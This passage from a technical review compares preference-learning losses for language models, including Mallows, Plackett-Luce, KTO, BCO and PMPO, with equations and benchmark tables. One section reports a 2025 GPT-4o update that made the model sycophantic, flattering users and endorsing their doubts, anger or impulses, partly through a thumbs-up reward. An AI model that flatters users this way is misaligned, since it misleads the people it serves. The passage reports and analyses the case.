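A small $\varphi$ means that nearly everyone gives the central ranking. With the distance that Tang and Feng chose, a response comes first with a probability proportional to $\varphi^m$, where $m$ is the number of better responses in the list. For three responses and $\varphi = 0.5$, the probabilities are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. In a pair, the better response wins with probability $1/(1+\varphi)$, here 0.67, whether the two are nearly equal or one is nonsense. The model therefore assumes that annotators can tell any two responses to a prompt apart equally well. It doesn't solve the problem of near-copies either, since adding a copy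 of the better response to the pair lowers the worse one's chance of coming first from 0.33 to 0.14.

The exact Mallows loss changes in jumps, so Tang and Feng smooth it. For a pair it becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mallows}} = -\log \varphi(x)\; \sigma(s_l - s_w)$$

They estimate $\varphi(x)$ from the model's uncertainty about each next token, using it as a measure of disagreement among annotators without needing any annotations. Apart from the factor $-\log\varphi(x)$, the push is 0.25 when the two implicit rewards are equal and only 0.02 when the policy has the pair wrong by 4, where DPO's push is 0.98. Pairs that the policy gets badly wrong therefore have little effect on training, which helps if their labels are mistaken. For the top two of five responses, the loss gives the comparison between first and second place four times the weight of any other comparison, although these two may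 be the hardest to tell apart.

In the experiments, the model to be trained wrote five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model ranked them. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, in percent, with the judge in brackets for Arena-Hard:

| Loss and feedback | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard (GPT-4.1-mini) | Arena-Hard (GPT-5-mini) | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
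| DPO, best and worst | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 | 1.5 |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 | – | 11.5 |
| Plackett-Luce, best of five | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 25.1 | 3.5 |
| Plackett-Luce, top two | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 24.9 | 3.5 |
| Mallows, best and worst | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 27.4 | 1.5 |
| Mallows, top two | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 | 3.5 |

The Mallows loss with the top two beat DPO by 12.8 points on the raw AlpacaEval score but by only 0.7 after correcting for length, so much of the gain probably came from longer responses. On Arena-Hard, the advantage disappeared when GPT-5-mini was the judge. After length correction, the method was better than DPO for a Mistral model (29.6% against 23.3%) but worse for a Gemma model (55.6% against 58.0%). With a single pair per prompt, the Mallows loss still gained 8.5 of the 12.8 raw points, so changing the loss mattered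 more than adding places to the ranking.

Ranking more of the responses did not help much. Ordering the top two, three or four of five responses gave Arena-Hard scores of 37.2%, 37.7% and 37.4%. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower-ranked responses are harder to tell apart and that ordering them adds noise.

Training on all the implied pairs did worst, but double counting may not be the reason, since some of those pairs contain responses much closer in quality than the best and the worst. In a test with image generators, *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) found that DPO did best when trained on the pairs with the largest reward gap, worst on those with the smallest, and in between on all pairs.

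### The ranked f-divergence method

Haldar and colleagues do not model how annotators produce a ranking. They build two distributions, one that favors responses from high places and one that favors responses from low places, and train the policy to separate them. An f-divergence is a measure of how different two distributions are, and each choice of measure gives a different loss. With the measure called total variation, the loss for one ranking is

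$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TV}} = -\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, \sigma(s_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of place $i$ as a preferred response minus its weight as a rejected one. In their experiments with five responses, the weights work out at 0.40, 0.26, 0.07, −0.19 and −0.54. Training therefore raises the implicit rewards of the top three responses and lowers those of the bottom two.

For a single ranking, this loss is lowest when the top three implicit rewards are all as high as possible, so it does not preserve the order among them. The method's theorem allows this because it guarantees only that a better response never gets a lower implicit reward than a worse one. In effect, the loss turns a ranking into good and bad labels, with a cutoff based on a response's place in the list instead of its quality. If all five responses are good, training still pushes two of them down. Another version,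 based on the reverse KL divergence, gives the middle places finite targets of 2.0, 0.4 and −1.1 for a single ranking.

For the experiments, four models of different strength wrote five responses to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them. The team kept only rankings without ties in which neighboring responses differed by at least 0.5 in reward, which left 2,279 of 3,854. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had written the worst response in 80% of the rankings before this filtering. The table gives the trained policy's win rate against the same model before training, in percent:

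| Method | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 81.2 | 65.8 | 94.8 | 55.3 |
| Reverse KL | 70.1 | 69.1 | 88.3 | 51.2 |
| Mallows | 58.8 | 61.7 | 83.2 | 50.8 |
| Plackett-Luce | 56.5 | 51.3 | 68.9 | 48.6 |

The divergence methods had the highest win rates with all four models, but these weren't corrected for response length. The filtering also left only clearly separable responses, so the test can't show how well the method works on lists in which several responses are about equally good.

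### Rankings that may be wrong

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, keep the Plackett-Luce loss but assume that each recorded ranking may be wrong with some probability $q$. Since nobody knows the correct order in that case, they use the one with the highest loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = (1-q)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\text{recorded order}) + q\, \max_{\text{orders}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}$$

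The worst order is always the reverse of the policy's current order, so there is no need to try all $k!$ orders. With implicit rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the recorded order has a loss of 0.72 and the reverse order has a loss of 3.72. With $q = 0.05$, the total loss is 0.87. The worst-case loss grows as the implicit rewards spread out, so at some point training stops separating them. For two responses that the policy already ranks correctly, the total loss is the soft-label loss with $p = 0.95$. The method uses the same $q$ for every list, so it does not distinguish a list of nearly equal responses from one with an obvious order.

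The team tested it on UltraFeedback's lists of four responses by corrupting the training rankings. One kind of corruption swapped the two neighbors with the closest scores, and the other moved a lower response to first place. They measured the result with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. These are the scores for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model:

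| Training rankings | DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, $q = 0.05$ | Robust, $q = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Closest neighbors swapped in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Wrong first place in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong first place in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

With the ordinary Plackett-Luce loss, swapping the closest neighbors in every ranking worsened the result by only 0.04, so the exact order of nearly equal responses mattered little. The robust loss helped noticeably only when every ranking had the wrong response in first place and the smaller $q$ was used.

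Wu and colleagues also had the policy generate new candidates during training and used a reward model to rank them. Going from two candidates to four lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses from 25.0% to 23.8%. When training allowed for errors, with $q = 0.05$, the same change raised the win rate from 27.7% to 28.9%.

### Groups that rank differently

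Rankings may also conflict because people want different things. A mixture of Plackett-Luce models gives each group its own rewards. If group $c$ produces a share $\alpha_c$ of the rankings, then

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \sum_c \alpha_c\, P_c(\text{ranking})$$

To fit this model, *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) alternates between estimating the probability that each ranking came from each group and retraining each group's policy with those probabilities as weights.

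Short rankings may not be enough to identify the groups. Suppose half of the annotators rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. If each annotator ranks only two or three responses, the data look the same as if the groups preferred A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. One cannot tell from such data whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. In general, some mixtures of $k$ groups are indistinguishable when rankings have $2k-1$ responses or fewer, so pairs are too short even for two groups.

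Li and colleagues lengthen the rankings by generating extra responses and placing them below the originals. They prove that longer rankings can make the groups identifiable, but the proof assumes that any response, including a generated one, can reach the top places. Their training data doesn't meet this assumption, because the generated responses are always ranked last.

In one test, the groups were UltraFeedback's four criteria, on prompts where the criteria gave different rankings. The method assigned 70.9% of the rankings to the right criterion, compared with 27.2% for the best of three Bradley-Terry mixtures, which was barely above chance. It put 75.0% of pairs in the right order. This fell to 65.5% with one model for all criteria, to 70.7% without the generated responses, and to 71.6% when the team split the rankings into pairs. Separating the groups thus improved accuracy more than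 adding generated responses or keeping the rankings whole. The result without generated responses is surprisingly good, since four responses are in theory too few to identify four groups. It probably helps that similar responses rank high on a criterion such as truthfulness across many prompts.

### Whether trained policies rank responses correctly

All these methods rank responses by implicit reward, but the policy generates text according to its probabilities, which can rank the responses differently. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. Zephyr-7B, a model trained with DPO, reached 42%, or 54% after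 a correction for length. Perfect optimization at typical values of $\beta$ would have given about 99% without the correction and 98% with it.

The reference model explains much of this gap. Let $c$ be the logarithm of how many times more likely the rejected response is under the reference model. The policy ranks the pair correctly only if

$$s_w - s_l \ge \beta c$$

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer responses tend to be less probable. If the preferred response has 50 more tokens than the rejected one, each with a probability of about 37%, and the texts are otherwise equally likely, $c$ is 50. With $\beta = 0.1$, correcting the ranking then requires the implicit rewards to differ by 5 and the DPO loss to fall from 0.69 to 0.007. When Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked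 training pairs by the point of lowest validation loss. Most of the reduction in loss came from widening the difference on pairs already in the right order.

A policy with low ranking accuracy may still write good responses. A long, excellent answer can be less likely than a short, mediocre one because it has more tokens. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) objects that ranking accuracy also counts pairs of responses that the policy would hardly ever produce. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

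Later work is consistent with the finding. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) lists the difficulty of correcting wrong rankings among DPO's limitations, and *FocalPO* (2025) accepts this difficulty and concentrates training on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. Haldar and colleagues' results (2026) also fit, even though they corrected for length and used only clearly separated responses. Their 7-billion-parameter model ordered 67.9% of pairs correctly before training and 68.5% to 70.0% afterward, depending on the method. A 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 48.6% to at most 56.6%, so the choice of starting model mattered more than any of the ranking losses.

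## Labels of good and bad without pairs

A ranking requires several responses to the same prompt, but someone using a chatbot usually sees one response and may press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These labels are easy to collect in large numbers. DPO cannot use them because it requires pairs, but several other methods can train a policy on single responses labeled good or bad.

### Kahneman-Tversky optimization

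Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the shape of their loss from prospect theory, an account of how people judge uncertain outcomes by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People compare an outcome with a reference point, become less sensitive to changes far from that point, and usually feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) applies this to a response in four steps:

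1. Implicit reward: as in DPO, $s = \beta \log \rho_\theta(y)$. It is positive if the policy gives the response a higher probability than the reference model does.
2. Reference point: $z = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses.
3. Value: $\sigma(s - z)$ for a good response and $\sigma(z - s)$ for a bad one.
4. Class weights: $\lambda_D$ for good (desirable) responses and $\lambda_U$ for bad (undesirable) ones.

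The loss is the weighted distance of the value from its maximum of 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big(1 - \sigma(s - z)\big) & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\big(1 - \sigma(z - s)\big) & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

With both weights at 1 and $z = 0.5$, a response with an implicit reward of $s = 1.5$ has a loss of 0.27 if it is labeled good and 0.73 if it is labeled bad. If training raises $s$ and $z$ by the same amount, the loss stays the same, so the policy has to learn what distinguishes good responses from its other responses.

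Sampling from the policy at every step would be slow, so KTO estimates $z$ from the training batch. It matches each prompt with the response to a different prompt, averages the log ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. Removing the reference point $z$ lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school mathematics from 53.5% to 49.5%.

The weights could express loss aversion, but both are 1 by default. When the classes are unequal, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good responses 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With one good response for every ten bad ones, $\lambda_U$ stays at 1 and $\lambda_D$ is between 10 and 15. This favors gains over losses, the opposite of the loss aversion that prospect theory attributes to people. They suggest that most benchmarks reward good outputs more than they punish bad ones, and that giving bad responses more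 weight may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic language.

### Binary classifier optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the labels as an ordinary classification problem. Their method, BCO, trains the implicit reward to predict the label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(s - \delta) & \text{if the label is good} \\ -\log \sigma(\delta - s) & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

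They prove that this loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss. Take a good and a bad response to the same prompt, and let $a = s_w - \delta$ and $b = \delta - s_l$. Then

$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b}) = 1 + e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-a} + e^{-b}$$

The logarithm of the left side is the sum of the two BCO losses. The DPO loss is $\log(1+e^{-(a+b)})$, which is always smaller. A low BCO loss therefore guarantees a low DPO loss, but a policy can have a low DPO loss and a high BCO loss. For example, if the implicit rewards are 5 and 3 and $\delta = 0$, the DPO loss is 0.13 and the BCO losses add up to 3.06.

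The reward shift $\delta$ narrows this gap. The extra terms $e^{-a} + e^{-b}$ are smallest when $\delta$ is halfway between the two rewards. In the example, $\delta = 4$ reduces the sum to 0.63. Without pairs there is no such midpoint, so BCO sets $\delta$ halfway between the average implicit reward of all good responses and that of all bad ones.

The bound also assumes that the good and bad responses answer the same prompts. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up will be for writing and most thumbs-down for code, and the policy may learn to distinguish writing from code instead of good responses from bad ones. BCO therefore trains a small classifier to estimate, from the prompt alone, the probability $p$ that an example comes from the good set, and multiplies the loss of each bad response by $p/(1-p)$. A bad response to a coding prompt with $p = 0.2$ gets a weight of 0.25,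 and a bad response to a writing prompt with $p = 0.8$ gets a weight of 4. This makes the mix of prompts similar in the two sets, but it gives the least weight to thumbs-down on the tasks that the chatbot does worst.

In a test with a 1.6-billion-parameter model, the win rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses was 12.2% with neither technique, 13.8% with the reward shift, 14.8% with the prompt weights and 16.2% with both.

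### Learning from good or bad responses alone

Researchers at Google DeepMind developed a method, PMPO, that works even if every label is the same. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, start from the probability $p(y)$ that a response is good. Their target is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $p(y)$ and then rescaled. To approach this target, training maximizes the left side of the following equation. Since $p(y)$ is one minus the probability $n(y)$ that the response is bad, the left side can also be written without any good labels:

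$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p(y) \log \pi_\theta(y) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \log \pi_\theta(y) - \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, n(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

The last term lowers the probability of bad responses. The term before it equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ plus a constant, and it keeps the policy close to the reference model.

The Everest responses show why training on bad labels alone needs this anchor. Suppose the reference model gives A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and the only label says that C is bad. Without the anchor, the objective is $-0.2 \log \pi_\theta(C)$. It grows without limit as the probability of C approaches zero, and nothing determines where that probability goes, so the policy could produce gibberish. With the anchor, the two terms for C cancel, leaving $0.5 \log \pi_\theta(A) + 0.3 \log \pi_\theta(B)$. This is highest at 62.5%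 for A and 37.5% for B, the same result as training on good labels for A and B. With the anchor at half strength, a term of $-0.1 \log \pi_\theta(C)$ remains, and the objective can again grow without limit.

The full method has separate weights for good responses, bad responses and the anchor. When Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained simulated robots, learning from bad labels alone required a strong anchor, while the anchor's strength hardly mattered with good labels alone. They also trained a 2-billion-parameter language model, sampling four responses to each prompt and labeling the two with the highest rewards good and the other two bad. The model learned from either kind of label alone, but learned faster from both.

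### Where to draw the line

All three methods assume that good can be separated from bad. Abdolmaleki and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, although their derivation starts from a probability of being good, which could be 0.5 for a middling response. The separation is natural when a program either passes or fails its tests. In the language-model experiment, however, it depended only on the ranking of the four responses, so two counted as bad even if all four were excellent.

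To turn ratings into labels of good and bad, a developer has to choose a cutoff. If ratings run from 1 to 10 and everything above 5 is labeled good, a 6 gets the same label as a 10 and the opposite label from a 5, although the same annotator might rate the same response 5 one day and 6 another. At the start of training, KTO pushes a response rated 5 down as strongly as one rated 1, and a response rated 6 up as strongly as one rated 10. Jung and colleagues labeled UltraFeedback responses good only if their helpfulness score was 5 out of 5. In the Everest example, that cutoff would give B, a correct answer rated 4, the same bad label as C, an incorrect answer.

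Later in training, the push depends on how far the implicit reward is from the reference point. For a response with a good label, the pushes are:

| Implicit reward minus reference point | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| BCO | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Responses far above or below the reference point have almost no effect on KTO's updates. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against wrong labels, since a "good" label on a response that the policy has learned to avoid may be a mistake, but they warn that KTO may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. Clearly good or bad responses soon move away from the reference point and lose their influence, while middling responses with conflicting labels tend to stay near it, where KTO's updates are largest. The least informative labels can therefore end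 up with the most influence.

The BCO and KTO losses also treat disagreement differently. Suppose many people label the same response and a share $q$ of them call it good. The BCO loss is lowest when the implicit reward is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ above the reference point, which is 0 if half of them call it good and 2.2 if 90% do. With enough labels, BCO can therefore learn that a response is middling, even though each label is only good or bad. KTO, with equal weights and a fixed reference point, keeps pushing the response up if $q$ is above one half and down if it is below, only more slowly when the vote is close. Most datasets have one label per response, so a middling response is pushed at full strength in a direction that depends partly on chance.

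Labeling a response bad can also penalize what it does well. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, faced an extreme form of this problem when they trained a model to write like a particular user. They labeled that user's texts good and other users' texts bad, which also penalized the competent writing that all the texts shared. To correct this, they estimated how much the two sets overlapped and subtracted a matching share of the loss that the good texts would have if they were labeled bad. In principle, the same correction could help when some of the responses labeled bad are only mediocre.

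### Keeping only the clear cases

Developers can also discard responses with middling scores. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model write 54,236 responses. Three copies of another model, Qwen3-8B, scored them from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factual accuracy and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and could subtract up to 0.15 from each score. The researchers labeled a response good if all three scores were at least 7 and bad if none was above 4, provided the scores did not vary too much. This left 1,871 responses, or 3.45%. The mean score was 9.23 for good responses and 2.42 for bad ones.

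Most of the discarded responses were not in dispute, although the team describes the filter in terms of agreement among evaluators. The median variance among the three scores was zero, so at least half of all candidates received three identical scores, and the filter discarded over 25,000 of these. Average scores were about 5.5 for each quality, so the filter mainly removed responses that the evaluators consistently found middling.

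KTO training on the 1,871 filtered responses raised the Mistral model's score from 7.41 to 7.50 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4o graded from 1 to 10. Training instead on 20,000 labels from UltraFeedback lowered the score to 7.25, and training on 1,871 randomly chosen candidates lowered it to 7.10. GPT-4o also compared the responses of the model trained on filtered data with those of a model trained with SimPO, another preference method. It preferred the former in 50% of comparisons and the latter in 27%. With a Llama model, however, training on filtered responses lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.85 to 7.80.

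Some of the Mistral results are hard to reconcile. Without the flaw check, the filter kept 2,043 responses and the score was only 7.24, so using the check to remove 172 responses seems to have added 0.26 points. Yet switching to a different evaluator replaced more than a quarter of the selected responses and changed the score by only 0.05. The results support removing unclear labels, but they don't support the exact threshold.

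Three kinds of information are lost with the other 96.55%:

- The difference between decent and excellent. The policy sees examples with average scores near 9 and near 2, though most of its own responses are in between.
- Responses that are good in one way and bad in another. One candidate claimed that fasting cures diabetes and prevents cancer. It scored 6 for helpfulness, 3 for accuracy and 7 for conciseness, so the method discarded it instead of labeling it bad.
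- Tasks that the criteria suit poorly. The model's mathematics score fell from 6.45 to 5.70. Yao and colleagues suggest that the conciseness evaluator may have penalized long derivations and that few mathematical prompts survived. DPO on unfiltered data lowered the score even more, so filtering may not be the only cause.

### When a thumbs-up does not mean quality

Even a clear label may measure something other than quality. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger or impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that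 something went wrong. But users sometimes favor more agreeable responses, and OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The thumbs data were one of several changes in the update, so this case can't tell us what effect they would have had alone. Moving the line between good and bad would not have solved the problem, because a user who presses thumbs-up after hearing that a poor plan is brilliant may be entirely sure of the label. Tests of the update on a small share of users also looked positive. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

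### KTO and DPO on the same data

Developers can turn pairs into labels by calling each preferred response good and each rejected one bad, which lets them compare KTO and DPO directly. But in many pairs both responses are good or both are bad, so one of them gets the wrong label. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this conversion naive and were surprised that KTO still did as well as DPO or better.

The most recent comparison involves agents that search the web over many steps. In *Bathys*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected successful and failed searches, and used them as separately labeled examples for KTO and as pairs for DPO. A good search was complete and reached an answer that the evidence supported. Bad searches included those with wrong answers, timeouts or unsupported conclusions. They tested the methods on 200 questions from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to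 find online.

| Study | Model | Measure | Before | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | Grade-school mathematics | 39.0% | 40.0% | 53.5% |
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Wins against responses from the dataset | 52.5% | 60.0% | 65.2% |
| Yao and colleagues | Mistral-7B | MT-Bench, 1 to 10 | 7.41 | 7.08 | 7.25 |
| Chen and colleagues | Bathys 9B | BrowseComp | 53.5% | 49.5% | 57.0% |
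| Chen and colleagues | Bathys 27B | BrowseComp | 65.0% | 63.5% | 66.5% |

KTO did better in every row, but several of the differences are small. A score on 200 questions has a sampling error of about 3.5 points, and KTO's advantage for the larger search agent is six questions. KTO also made the smaller agent time out on 20.0% of questions, up from 9.5%, even though timeouts were labeled bad. In contrast, Jung and colleagues found that KTO achieved only about half of DPO's gain on an Anthropic dialogue dataset.

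KTO may succeed partly because its loss scores each response separately. Lowering the probability of a good response always raises its KTO loss if the reference point stays the same. DPO's loss can decrease even when the good response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls further, a problem called likelihood displacement. If the learning rate is too high, though, KTO can also make good responses less likely.

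Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that KTO handles contradictory preferences better. They prove that if most people prefer $y_a$ and a minority prefers $y_b$, DPO's best policy may produce $y_b$ more often than $y_a$, while a KTO step makes $y_a$ more likely relative to $y_b$. But this compares DPO's final policy with the change from one KTO step. DPO's best policy also makes $y_a$ more likely relative to $y_b$ than it was under the reference model, and produces $y_b$ more often only if the reference model strongly favored it. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend DPO for consistent preferences with little noise, and KTO for noisy preferences or data that already consist of good and bad labels.

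### Unequal numbers of good and bad labels

KTO can work with very unequal numbers of good and bad examples if developers adjust the weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good responses, raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33, and still got a better 7-billion-parameter model than with DPO on the full data. The discarded responses may still have been useful. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) trained a model that generates text by filling in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. They removed good or bad examples while keeping the total weights of the two classes equal. Removing either kind made the model worse, but removing good examples hurt much more.

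Training can suffer more when good and bad responses come from different kinds of prompts than when their numbers are unequal. Jung and colleagues built a training set in which most of the good responses came from one task and most of the bad ones from another. On the task that supplied mainly bad responses, KTO and BCO without prompt weights both performed worse than the starting model, while BCO with the weights performed better than it.

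### Whether bad labels carry more information

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that developers should mainly teach models what people reject. In Cheng's account, no finite set of preferences can fully describe what makes one response better than another, because that depends on the user, the purpose and many qualities at once. Errors such as false statements or malware are separate and can be checked. Each prohibition rules out some responses and never readmits others, so in Cheng's view enough prohibitions leave mostly acceptable responses. Cheng cites work in which training only against wrong mathematical solutions did as well as standard reinforcement learning.

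A robotics experiment by Abdolmaleki and colleagues offers some support. A robot learning to stack objects earned a reward of 24 when it imitated all recorded attempts and 27 when it imitated only those labeled good. It earned 77 when it imitated all attempts and also trained against the bad ones, and 93 when it used all three signals. However, the researchers deliberately chose data with few good labels so that the bad ones would matter a great deal.

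Cheng's argument has several weak points:

- It is about specific errors, but a bad label does not identify the error. A thumbs-down on a response with one false sentence and nine true ones pushes all ten down.
- How much a label reveals depends on how rare it is. If 90% of responses are bad, a good label carries 3.3 bits of information and a bad one 0.15. If 90% are good, these figures are reversed.
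- Learning from bad labels alone works only if the reference model already gives good responses often enough. In the PMPO derivation, the anchor supplies the information about what is good.
- Cheng cites KTO's greater weight on losses as support, but KTO's default weights are equal and its authors recommend favoring good responses. The experiment by Jindal and colleagues also points the other way.
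- Prohibitions can conflict. A rule against leaving out important caveats and a rule against long-winded answers may both apply to the same response.

Cheng also blames sycophancy on asking people which response is better, and expects prohibitions to avoid it. But a "bad" label can also encourage sycophancy if users press thumbs-down when a model corrects them. Cheng presents no experiments and accepts that prohibitions alone may not be able to define helpfulness, creativity and tone. The argument is therefore strongest for errors that someone can check.

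## Pairs that are close, both good or both bad

A preference pair shows which response is better but, unlike a good/bad label, not whether either response is good. DPO trains in the same way on pairs with one good and one bad response, two good responses, or two bad ones.

### Three cases behind one preference

With $\Delta_\theta$ for the difference between the pair's implicit rewards, each DPO step moves the policy's parameters in the direction

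$$\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

Nothing in this formula depends on how good either response is. To see the effect, add a second wrong answer to the Everest example, D: "Water cannot boil there, because it is too cold." Suppose the policy gives A and B (both correct) 30% of the time each, and C and D (both wrong) 20% each. Suppose also that training can adjust each response separately. DPO then raises the preferred response's logit, its log-probability before normalization, and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount. After each has moved by 1, the probabilities in percent are:

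| Training pair | A | B | C | D | Correct answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| A over C: good and bad | 58.7 | 21.6 | 5.3 | 14.4 | 80.3 |
| A over B: both good | 61.5 | 8.3 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 69.8 |
| C over D: both bad | 24.6 | 24.6 | 44.7 | 6.0 | 49.3 |

Training on A over C does what a developer wants. Training on A over B makes B, a correct answer, lose almost three quarters of its probability. The total probability of correct answers still rises here, but if A had started out rarer than B, the total would have fallen at first, because B would have lost more than A gained. Training on C over D makes C, a wrong answer, more than twice as likely. These changes happen early in training. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards differ by only 0.2 at this point, and the loss has fallen only from 0.69 to 0.60.

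A developer would probably want the probabilities of A and B to rise and those of C and D to fall. KTO can train for this, but only with labels that show which responses are good.

DPO also magnifies small preferences. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy at which the DPO loss is lowest, assuming that the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are independent of each other. If $p_w(y)$ and $p_l(y)$ are the shares of response $y$ among the preferred and the rejected responses, then

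$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p_w(y)}{p_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If annotators choose at random between equally good responses, each response is preferred as often as it is rejected, and the policy stays at the reference model. But if annotators prefer one response in 60% of its comparisons and another in 50%, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's grows by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. When each pair is judged only once, one response wins 100% of that pair's comparisons, even if the annotator chose at random between equally good responses.

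### When the preferred response loses probability

In the Everest example, the preferred response always gains probability. In a real policy, all responses share the same parameters, so a step that makes the rejected response less likely can also make the preferred one less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied this effect, called likelihood displacement, in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to responses about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

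In their simplest experiment, a single prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and the answers were one word long. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. The preferred word also lost probability when the two answers were opposites. When they trained Llama to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

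"Yes" can gain because of how a language model chooses words. The model summarizes the text so far in a hidden vector, and the logit of each possible next word is the inner product of that vector with a vector for the word. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Suppose the vectors have only one coordinate, negativity, which is 3 for "Never", 2 for "No" and −2 for "Yes". The difference is $2 - 3 = -1$, so a step of size 1 changes the logits by −3, −2 and +2. "No" gains on "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains on both. Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, and training also changes the word vectors, but Razin and colleagues prove that the same geometry determines which words gain.

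For longer responses, they derive a measure of similarity called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors over all positions in the preferred and the rejected response, then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. The team trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. Preferred responses gained probability in the groups with low scores and lost more of it as the scores rose. Similarity in wording did not predict the losses.

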